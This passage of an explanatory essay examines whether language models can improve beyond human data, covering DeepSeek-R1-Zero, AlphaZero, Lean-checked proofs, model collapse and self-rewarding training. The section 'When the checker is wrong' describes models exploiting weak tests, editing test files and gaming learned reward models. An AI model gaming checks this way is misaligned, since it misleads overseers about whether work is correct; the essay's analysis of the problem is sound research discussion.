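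During training, the accuracy of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score.

The model's solutions also grew longer, and they increasingly included checks of earlier steps and second attempts using a different method. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. DeepSeek presents these changes as the model developing its own strategies. That is fair in that no demonstration in this stage taught them, but people often write "wait, that can't be right" on the internet, so the rewards may mostly have reinforced a habit the model had already learned from text.

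R1-Zero's solutions were unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. For R1, the version released as a product, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer answers they can read. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a later stage trained the model on about 800,000 samples, which combined the best of its own solutions with material on other subjects.

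### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Like a judge's choice between two answers, a pass or a fail carries at most one bit, and less when it is predictable. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the average is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits

A failure is no news if the model nearly always fails.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
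|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| 15.6% | 0.62 | 93% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

(R1-Zero began at 15.6% on the AIME, but that is an average over questions, some of which it would have solved far more often than others.)

The pass-or-fail results of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers carry at most one bit each, so they would all fit in 700 kilobytes. Patel similarly points out that a single attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens and still yield only about one bit.

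Human text still matters for a model that learns from rewards because, as Patel argued against Sutton, random tokens almost never earn one. A model picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 10<sup>47</sup> attempts to produce one particular ten-token answer. Training on text raises the success rate enough for some attempts to pass, even if the text doesn't contain the solution.

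Programs that play board games don't have this problem. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random moves and, after three days of training, won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

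AlphaZero could start from random play because its opponent was equally weak. Two random players of Go each win about half their games, so the result provides close to a full bit of information from the first game. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and the success rate stays near one half. AlphaZero also learned from more than the result of each game, because it searched ahead before every move and trained its network to give higher probability to the moves that the search ranked higher. A mathematics problem has no opponent that starts as weak as the model and improves with it.

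As Patel points out, AlphaGo and AlphaZero were both superhuman, so starting from human games did not limit AlphaGo to human-level play. He concludes that human data isn't necessarily harmful but stops being much help at a large enough scale. That holds for Go, but nobody has yet shown that language models can do without starting from human text.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If a model learns only from problems it already solves sometimes, training might make it more reliable without teaching it anything new. Yue and colleagues argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. With one attempt per problem, models trained on verifiable rewards did better than their base models. With hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and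 often solved more problems.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. Training on problems like A changes how the model answers, and by chance no attempt at B succeeds during training, so none is rewarded. The success rate rises to 90% on A but falls to zero on B. The average for a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model solves only A.

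One reply is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of guessing the right one at least once. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models then stayed ahead of the base models. Another reply is that Yue's models had not trained for long enough. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, and reported that the trained model could solve some tasks on which the base model failed however many attempts it had.

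Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A base model gives every possible text some probability, including a correct proof of any provable theorem, so in a trivial sense training can never add an ability. But if training raised a proof's probability from one in a trillion to one in two, it would be odd to say the model could already prove the theorem. Training on groups of 16 attempts could not produce that increase directly, because a group would almost certainly not contain the proof. It would have to progress through easier problems, each of which the model already solves occasionally.

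So it is more useful to ask whether there are enough problems of the right difficulty for models to learn from. Yue's result suggests that ordinary training runs leave gaps, and Liu's suggests that at least some close with more training time and more varied problems.

### The problems, the tests and the goal

Somebody has to supply those problems. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and went through its question set 1.6 times. That implies about 208,000 questions, each of which needed a known answer or a set of test cases.

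OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early system for proving theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Researchers collected a set of statements by hand, without proofs, ranging from easy to about as hard as the target test. The system could prove only a few at first. Each new proof that Lean accepted became training data, and after eight rounds the system solved 41.2% of a collection of olympiad problems, where the previous best was 29.3%. Instead of writing those training proofs, people chose the statements and arranged for the difficulty to rise in steps.

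Patel, setting out the case for Sutton's view, calls such environments "human furnished playgrounds" that teach the skills their makers have prescribed. On this view, rewards decided by a program are an indirect form of human data. For example, a person chooses list sorting as the task and writes the tests for it, and the model learns to sort.

People choose the goals of these environments, but the amount of human work each one needs varies widely. An engineer who spends a week building an environment to fix one failure has to spend another week on the next. The rules of Go fit on a page, and they were enough for AlphaZero to play millions of games. The proof checker Lean took years to build, but it can check a proof of any theorem that somebody states in it. People supplied all three, but only the engineer's environments tie a model's progress to how fast people work.

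Models can also write the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model invent programming puzzles and solve them. A puzzle might give a short program and an input and ask for the output, or give the program and an output and ask for an input that produces it. The computer checks the answer by running the program, so nobody has to provide an answer key. The model earned one reward for solving puzzles and another for inventing them. The reward for inventing a puzzle was 1 minus the solver's success rate, but a puzzle that the solver always or never solved earned nothing. This pushed the model to write puzzles that it could just barely solve, which produced the gradual increase in difficulty that OpenAI's researchers had created by hand.

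Zhao and colleagues report that their model did better on average in programming and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. This is good evidence against the claim that people must write each problem. It is weaker evidence against Patel's point as a whole, because the model had already learned from human text and code, the researchers chose the types of puzzle, and running a program could settle every puzzle.

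### When the checker is wrong

The rule a program uses to decide rewards may differ from what the developers wanted. A test suite with three cases will pass code that works only for those three. A program that compares only final answers will reward a correct number even if the reasoning before it is nonsense. If a model can change files in its environment, it may be able to change the test. If the answer key is wrong, only solutions that share its mistake will earn a reward.

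Training makes such loopholes worse because it favours rare successes so strongly. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, and one attempt in eight passes by exploiting the checker. That attempt has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct solution would have had. Exploits will become more common in later groups until they fill the group and no longer score above its average. Attempts that don't exploit the checker all fail, so they become less likely each time.

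DeepSeek used fixed rules for its reasoning tasks partly for this reason. It had observed that learned reward models are easier to exploit in large-scale training. No rule can judge general helpfulness, so DeepSeek used reward models for that part of R1's training. It limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led the model to exploit them.

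Fixed rules leave models fewer loopholes to exploit, but they don't remove them all. People have to notice when a high pass rate comes from a loophole and write a better rule, and this work grows as models get better at finding loopholes. A proof checker such as Lean is about as hard to fool as any checker in use, so mathematics is the most favourable case for doing without human judges.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

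On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and an average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that some results without a Lean version could have issues.

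OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a single sign error, the kind of mistake that the proof checker Lean is designed to catch. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

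The proof checker Lean has confirmed less than half of OpenAI's release of AI mathematics. In October, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted Lean versions for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had one. The two figures probably describe much the same proofs. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, 42% of which is 156, and the other manuscripts in a family are often consequences of the main result or alternative proofs.

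Human readers have to check the rest, and their verdicts so far are mixed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and that only one had been checked in Lean. He expects acceptance to take time.

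The proofs that Lean accepted are stronger evidence against the second premise than anything the models trained on old text have produced. If the Lean statements correctly express the intended theorems and the results are new, a model has written correct mathematics that was in nobody's training text. The proofs are weaker evidence of how independently the model worked. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat this claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

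It isn't clear who chose the problems, either. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these, and suggested that the model, rather than a person, had posed them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

### What Lean leaves to people

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted. Suppose someone tries to write that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but forgets the word "prime". Lean will accept a one-line proof, because infinitely many pairs of numbers differ by 2.

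The gap has already caused trouble with two much more prominent results. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

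The other result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Part of another prize problem is to prove that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, and OpenAI announced such a proof on 26 October. Five physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem specifically excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless further properties of the theory are also proved, which he says OpenAI has not done. His objection is about which statement counts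 as the prize problem. A proof checker cannot settle this, because the objection doesn't depend on any mistake in the Lean proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, through several proof checkers within a day and that all the steps were valid. Alpöge chose the approach but admits that he does not yet fully understand the parts Claude supplied. A few days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted that no one outside the team had yet reported confirming that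 the statement in the file is the Riemann Hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford was still 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

Checking a statement takes far less work than checking a 17-million-line proof, so Lean has removed most of the human labour from deciding whether such a proof is right. People still have to work out what a proof is good for. In December, Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relayed a New Scientist report that outside researchers, among them Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, had found the solution to a harder problem inside one of OpenAI's published proofs. That problem, about the minimum size of certain computing circuits, was not the main task anyone had set the model. A reward for proving the original statement would have been the same whether or not the proof also solved the harder problem.

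### The "Era of Experience"

Most of what people want from AI has no equivalent of Lean to check it. No software can certify a treatment for a disease or a design for a battery, so someone has to try it out. Silver and Sutton's essay on the "Era of Experience" proposes making such trials the main source of training. An agent would have one stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of separate conversations. It would act through computers, instruments and machines as well as text, and it would plan with a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the effects of its actions. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* summarises their forecast that learning from experience will eventually far outpace learning from human data.

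People would still set the goals. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps, and the user's later complaints could change how these are combined. This guards against some loopholes, such as an agent that maximises steps until the user is injured. Training would still need human judgement, but far less of it than when people compare every pair of answers.

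A larger difficulty is the time it takes to get a reward. A computer can compare a number with an answer key in a tiny fraction of a second. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had instead needed an hour-long test of a new alloy, one testing machine would have been busy for about 600 years. A well-designed system would need much less time, because a measured strength carries more information than a pass or a fail and many machines can run in parallel. But a faster chip cannot shorten an experiment that takes a month, and progress that depended on such experiments would be limited by how long they take, whether people or an AI ran the laboratory.

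Simulation avoids the wait, and it is part of the plan at Ineffable Intelligence, the company that Silver left DeepMind to found. The chip maker NVIDIA is working with the company on systems for models that learn "through simulation and experience" beyond human data. Such a model produces its own data as it goes, so the hardware has to let it act, observe, score and update in a tight loop. NVIDIA says the experience will be quite unlike human language and may need new kinds of model. Silver says researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what people already know, and his goal is to build systems that discover new knowledge for themselves.

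Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and that four of the six people it later named as cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has also invested. The company's announcements up to September 2026 cover money, staff and hardware but include no research results, so the only evidence for its plan so far is the record of AlphaZero and related systems.

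That record comes from games, where a simulator can be perfect because the rules define everything that can happen. Sutton himself doubts that this carries over to the real world. He and Javed hold what they call the "big world hypothesis", which Sequoia Capital's summary of their interview describes as the view that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep correcting. A model trained in a simulated laboratory could become very good at the simulation and still need tests on real alloys to find out where the simulation was wrong.

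## Models trained on their own outputs and judgements

A language model can write and grade thousands of answers in the time it takes to test one alloy. If developers could train it on those grades, they wouldn't need people or laboratories to correct it, and the third premise of the argument for a human limit would be false.

### Training a model to copy itself

Suppose a model gives "mat" a probability of 50% and "floor" and "sofa" 25% each after "The cat sat on the". Its developers have it complete the sentence many times and train a new model on the results. If *q* is the old model's distribution and *r* is the new one's, the new model's average loss is

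*L*(*r*) = *H*(*q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *r*)

Training on an old model's outputs uses the same formula as learning from human text, with the old model in place of the writers, so the best possible result is a copy of the old model. If training starts from the old model itself, the model doesn't change.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) conclude that matching its own output gives a model no direction in which to improve. They don't conclude that model-written text is useless. If a program removes every sentence with a spelling mistake from a model's output before a new model is trained on it, the new model will spell better, but the improvement comes from the program.

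### Model collapse

In practice, the new model learns from a finite sample, so the copy is inexact. Take a bell curve for people's heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and so a variance of 100. Draw 100 heights from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 heights from the new curve, and so on. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that gives the sample the highest probability, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. The variance of that curve is the average squared distance of the heights from their own mean. Because the sample's mean always lies a little closer to the sample than the true mean does, this variance is slightly too small on average:

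expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance

When *n* is 100, each round cuts the expected variance by 1%. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of its original value, and after 500 rounds it is below 1%.

Rare words disappear first. A word with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million draws. If it doesn't appear, a model that fits the sample exactly will never produce it. Zenil's team measures diversity as the probability that two draws give different words, and shows that each round of *N* draws multiplies this probability by 1 − 1/*N* on average, the same factor as for the heights.

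*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this process model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its outputs cover a narrow range and hardly resemble the original data.

Their theorem about bell curves uses a different estimate of the variance, which is correct on average. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance of any single chain of models still goes to zero with probability 1. For example, suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one round of each leaves 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of the variance. The variance grows very large in a few chains, which keeps the average constant while the variance in nearly all the others shrinks. The centre of the curve also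 drifts, and nothing corrects it.

Shumailov's team trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it rewrite the whole collection by continuing each block of 64 tokens, trained the next model on the result, and repeated this for nine generations. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34, meaning that the next token was as hard to predict as a choice among 34 equally likely ones. When later generations saw none of the original articles, perplexity on real text worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, it worsened only slightly.

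The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of sampling error. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuations, so the text was already less varied than the model's own distribution.

### Mixing in real data

A simple calculation shows why 10% helps so much. Suppose a tenth of each round's training text comes from the real distribution *p* and the rest comes from the latest model. Ignoring sampling error, a perfect learner ends up with

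*q*<sub>new</sub> = 0.1*p* + 0.9*q*

Subtracting *p* from both sides gives

*q*<sub>new</sub> − *p* = 0.9(*q* − *p*)

Every error in a probability therefore shrinks by a tenth each round. If people write "sofa" 25% of the time and the model's figure has dropped to 5%, the gap of 20 points shrinks to 18 points after one round, 7 after ten and 2 after 22. The Kullback–Leibler divergence shrinks by at least a tenth, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

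KL(*p* ‖ 0.1*p* + 0.9*q*) ≤ 0.9 KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

Sampling still adds some error each round, but the error no longer builds up without limit. In the long run, the model's figure for "sofa" would typically be off by about 10 points with 100 samples per round, and by about 1 point with 10,000.

The gap can still close if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. In the version by Zenil and colleagues, the fraction of the original gap that remains is the product of (1 − *α*) over all rounds, where *α* is each round's share of real data. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which falls to 1% after 99 rounds and continues towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never drops below one half. The sum of the shares over all rounds therefore matters more than the share in any one round.

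Developers get much of the protection against model collapse just by keeping their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most studies of collapse had replaced the data in each round, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories, and each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for the next round of training. The loss on real test stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones.

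The extra quantity of text does not explain this. When the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large collection written only by the latest model, performance still declined, though more slowly. Their mathematical analysis of simple linear models shows the same pattern. If each round's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching 100 times the first model's error after 100 rounds. If all the data is synthetic but the collection grows, round *i* adds 1/*i* of the first model's error, for a total of about 5 times that error after 100 rounds. If the old data stays, round *i* adds at most 1/*i*², and the total never exceeds about 1.6 times the first model's error.

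Keeping old data worked less well for a type of image model trained on photographs of faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. In these experiments, avoiding collapse means only that the error stays within bounds, not that the models learned anything they could not have learned from the original data.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment. So the data that prevents collapse doesn't have to be written by humans, as long as it stays the same while the models change. However, both GPT models had learned to write from people.

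### Working without people and working without correction

"Self-improvement" has at least two meanings. Yang and colleagues use it for any repeated process that runs without ongoing human supervision, even with outside help from proof checkers, automated tests or a stronger model. A much stricter meaning is a closed loop, in which the same model family supplies both the data and the judgement.

Zenil and colleagues base their argument on the difference between how much human labour a system needs and how much correction it receives. A system can need very little human labour and still receive plenty of correction, for instance by reading instruments, running experiments or submitting proofs to a checker. A chess program that plays only against itself is also open to correction, because the rules determine who won. Adding a large amount of human text, however, may correct very little if it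 only repeats what the model has already learned. They see the danger in a loop where the model supplies its own targets, evidence and judgements, because a rising score may then show only that its outputs match its own judgements more closely.

They also limit what a closed loop can achieve. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no calculation on existing data can produce information about the world that the data did not contain. In Silver's flat-Earth world, no amount of rereading would reveal an eclipse that nobody had recorded. But a calculation can make existing information usable. Suppose a prize is in one of eight boxes and the data lists what is in each. The full list gives the prize's location, which is 3 bits of information, but somebody who has read half the list has only 2 of those bits on average. Similarly, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, and a model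 that works them out can learn from them without any new data.

The paper's subtitle claims that self-improvement is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, its term for building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing them. The term covers any neural network that does these things, and the abstract describes the latest models from leading developers as already moving in this direction. The paper's argument against closed loops is therefore good, but it is weak when applied to the systems that developers are actually building.

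### Schaul's three conditions

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind reaches a more hopeful conclusion from a similar starting point. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines a system that receives nothing from outside, while an observer measures its performance but cannot pass on the results. He argues that an agent in such a system can master any ability if three conditions hold:

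1. The feedback inside the system is informative enough and agrees with what the observer wants.
2. The agent's experience covers everything the observer cares about.
3. The agent has enough capacity and computing power.

As an example, he describes a system that searches for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. It contains the proof checker Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures to prove, and a growing list of smaller results that the agent proposes for itself. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement in the collection. It might slowly learn to break hard problems into reusable parts until it reaches the hypothesis. (Alpöge's proof of 2026 is not a test of this idea, because a mathematician chose the approach.)

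Schaul calls this system closed because no new observations enter it, whereas Zenil's team would say that Lean corrects it from outside. They agree about the mathematics but use "closed" differently.

The condition on feedback is the hardest to meet in areas without a checker like Lean. In November 2024, Schaul judged that no training method for language models met it. Next-word prediction compares a model's output with real text, but a model that predicts well is not necessarily useful, and the method cannot extend beyond the text. Human preferences reflect what people want, but collecting them means the system is no longer closed. A reward model can replace people inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit it.

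His proposed solution is many narrow "language games", such as a negotiation or a debate, each with its own scoring rule. No single score would have to capture everything people want, and a judge could discard games after seeing what the agent learned from them. This makes the problem easier but doesn't remove it, since the judge would still have to know whether what the agent learned was good.

### When checking is easier than answering

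Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. If a model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them, it can learn from its own judgements, because they contain information that its typical answer does not.

The generation–verification gap is the difference in quality between the answers a model gives directly and the answers it selects after judging several of its own. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to earlier work by Song and others.

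Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts. As a judge, it accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 64%

The gap is 24 points, and a model that learns to imitate the accepted answers gains all of it. If the judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and the model would only be copying itself.

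The same arithmetic explains why progress stalls. On another question, the model might find a particular mistake convincing, so that it accepts 80% of its wrong answers and only 30% of its correct ones. Repeating the process then has opposite effects on the two questions:

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the right answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 100% |
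| Judge prefers the wrong answer | 40% | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Average | 40% | 42% | 46% | 50% |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 50% and then stops improving, because the model already gives the answers it judges best every time. More rounds would help only if the judge also improved or something outside the loop corrected it.

Sun and colleagues model this levelling off with equations borrowed from the physics of potential energy. They assume that the gap drives improvement and that answering improves faster than judging, so the gap shrinks along an exponential curve:

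gap at time *t* = final gap + (initial gap − final gap) × *e*<sup>−*ct*</sup>

where *c* sets how fast the curve falls. In their experiments, several models followed curves of this shape. In the theory, models that started with a larger gap also end up better. However, they measure ability by how little a model's own answers surprise it. They argue that this goes along with accuracy, but a model that was becoming certain of wrong answers, as in the second row of the table, would also appear to improve.

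Models can benefit from the gap without training. In *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), models attempted each programming problem over eight rounds. In each round, the model wrote two solutions and its own tests, ran the solutions against the tests, kept the best solution and listed mistakes to avoid next time. On 203 hard problems, OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 63.5% to 73.9% and o3 from 57.1% to 71.9%. For o4-mini, planning different approaches accounted for 3.0 points of the gain and running the tests for 7.4.

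Running the code provided some external feedback, although the title page describes this as self-improvement without any. The model chose the expected result of each test, so if it misread the problem, its tests would contain the same misreading. But a program that crashed would do so regardless of the expected result.

### AI feedback and self-rewarding models

For tasks such as writing a letter, the answer cannot be checked by running it on a computer, so the only check available within the training loop is the model's own opinion. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, bases that opinion on a list of principles written by people, for example that an answer should not help anybody commit a crime. The model answers a request, criticises its answer in light of a principle and rewrites it, and is trained to produce the rewritten version. A model then compares pairs of answers using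 the principles, and a reward model learns from its choices as it would from human ones.

This greatly reduces the number of human judgements needed, because a few pages of principles can guide any number of comparisons. But people still choose the principles, and in the original version they also judged which answers were helpful. Schaul warns that a model can learn to exploit AI feedback, especially when the kinds of answers it produces change during training.

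Models can also judge text they did not write. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered by a program trained on a Llama model's ratings of educational value. Training on this collection raised scores by 12% on one general test and 24% on another, compared with training on unfiltered pages. People wrote the pages, but the model's ratings replaced a great deal of human sorting.

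Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, went further and had one model act as both writer and judge. They expected that training on human preferences alone would keep models from becoming superhuman, and wanted a judge that improves along with the writer. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. After that, each round worked as follows:

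1. The model wrote four answers to each of several thousand new requests.
2. It scored every answer out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity, three times over, and the researchers averaged the scores.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, and DPO trained the model to prefer the better one.

The researchers then had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo:

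| Stage | Share of comparisons won | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 9.94% | |
| One round of its own judgements | 15.38% | 5.44 points |
| Two rounds | 20.44% | 5.06 points |
| Three rounds | 22.97% | 2.53 points |

The model also improved at judging, as measured by its agreement with human rankings, whereas the judge in the example of the two questions stayed fixed. But the gain halved in the last round, and Yuan and colleagues expect it to disappear. The model improved little or not at all in mathematics and logical reasoning, where an answer can be clear and relevant but still wrong.

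The win rates are based on another model's judgements, so they could partly reflect a style that both models favour. The training also relied on more human input than the 4,830 examples. A separate chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the new requests, and Meta had trained it on over a million human annotations.

### Majority votes as rewards

For questions with one short answer, developers can replace the judge with a vote. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and every attempt that reached it earns a reward of 1. The previous section's eight attempts to find the remainder when 7<sup>100</sup> is divided by 13 would have ended in a three-way tie, since 9, 1 and 3 each appeared twice. But if 24 of 64 attempts end in 9 and 20 end in 1, training makes 9, the correct remainder, more common, and the model improves without being told the answer.

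If the numbers were reversed, the same procedure would remove the correct answer. Voting helps for the same reason that a low temperature helped the chess models, and it fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. Unlike lowering the temperature, training on the votes changes the model's parameters, so what the model learns from easy questions could change the vote on harder ones. Without this effect, accuracy could not exceed that of the first vote.

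With this reward, the model also stops learning from a question once all its attempts agree, even if the answer is wrong.

### Self-training compared with true answers

In June 2026, Qi, Baby and colleagues at Google and two universities published *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, which measured how much a model loses by training on its own verdicts instead of true answers. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if Anna says "Ben and I are both knaves", she must be a knave, since a knight could not say so. Her statement is therefore false, so Ben is a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

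The model received puzzles without solutions, wrote several answers to each, and judged every answer repeatedly. The researchers kept an answer as a good or bad example only if enough of the verdicts agreed, then used DPO to train the model on pairs of good and bad answers. For comparison, they ran the same training but used the true solutions to determine which answers were good.

These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, on puzzles with two to eight people:

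| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, with answers revised after feedback | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round | 46.6% |
| Own verdicts on easy puzzles, then true answers on harder ones | 53.3% |
| True answers, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 53.3% |

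Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points between self-training and training on true answers. The 13-point figure compares one round of self-training with two stages of training on true answers. When the amount of training is the same, the gap is about 6 points for one round and 8.5 points for two stages.

In the row that combines both methods, the model did as well when its own verdicts replaced the true answers in the first of the two stages. This suggests a practical use for self-training, since only the second stage then needs an answer key. The reverse order worked much less well. After a round of training on true answers, a round on the model's own verdicts raised accuracy from 46.6% to 48.0% at best, and lowered it with some settings.

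Self-training also raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt but hardly changed its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts. The model became more reliable without noticeably widening the range of puzzles it could solve. This fits the example of the two questions, in which training moves the model towards answers it already produces. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern with verifiable rewards, so a shortage of new solutions is not unique to closed loops.

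Larger models did better as their own judges. The version with 1 billion parameters barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, because its judgements were too noisy. The version with 12 billion rose from 47.5% to 52.8% when it revised its answers after feedback, compared with 53.6% with one round of true answers. That 0.8-point gap is within the variation between runs. This is the best evidence here that a capable model can do without true answers, but it comes from one kind of logic puzzle, and true answers might have given better results again in a second stage.

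The gains were small on ordinary mathematics. After training on a broad set of problems that included proofs and science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on one mathematics test and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on another. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell flawed but plausible arguments from sound ones, though they note that the training problems also differed from the test problems.

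### Predicted rewards corrected by real experiments

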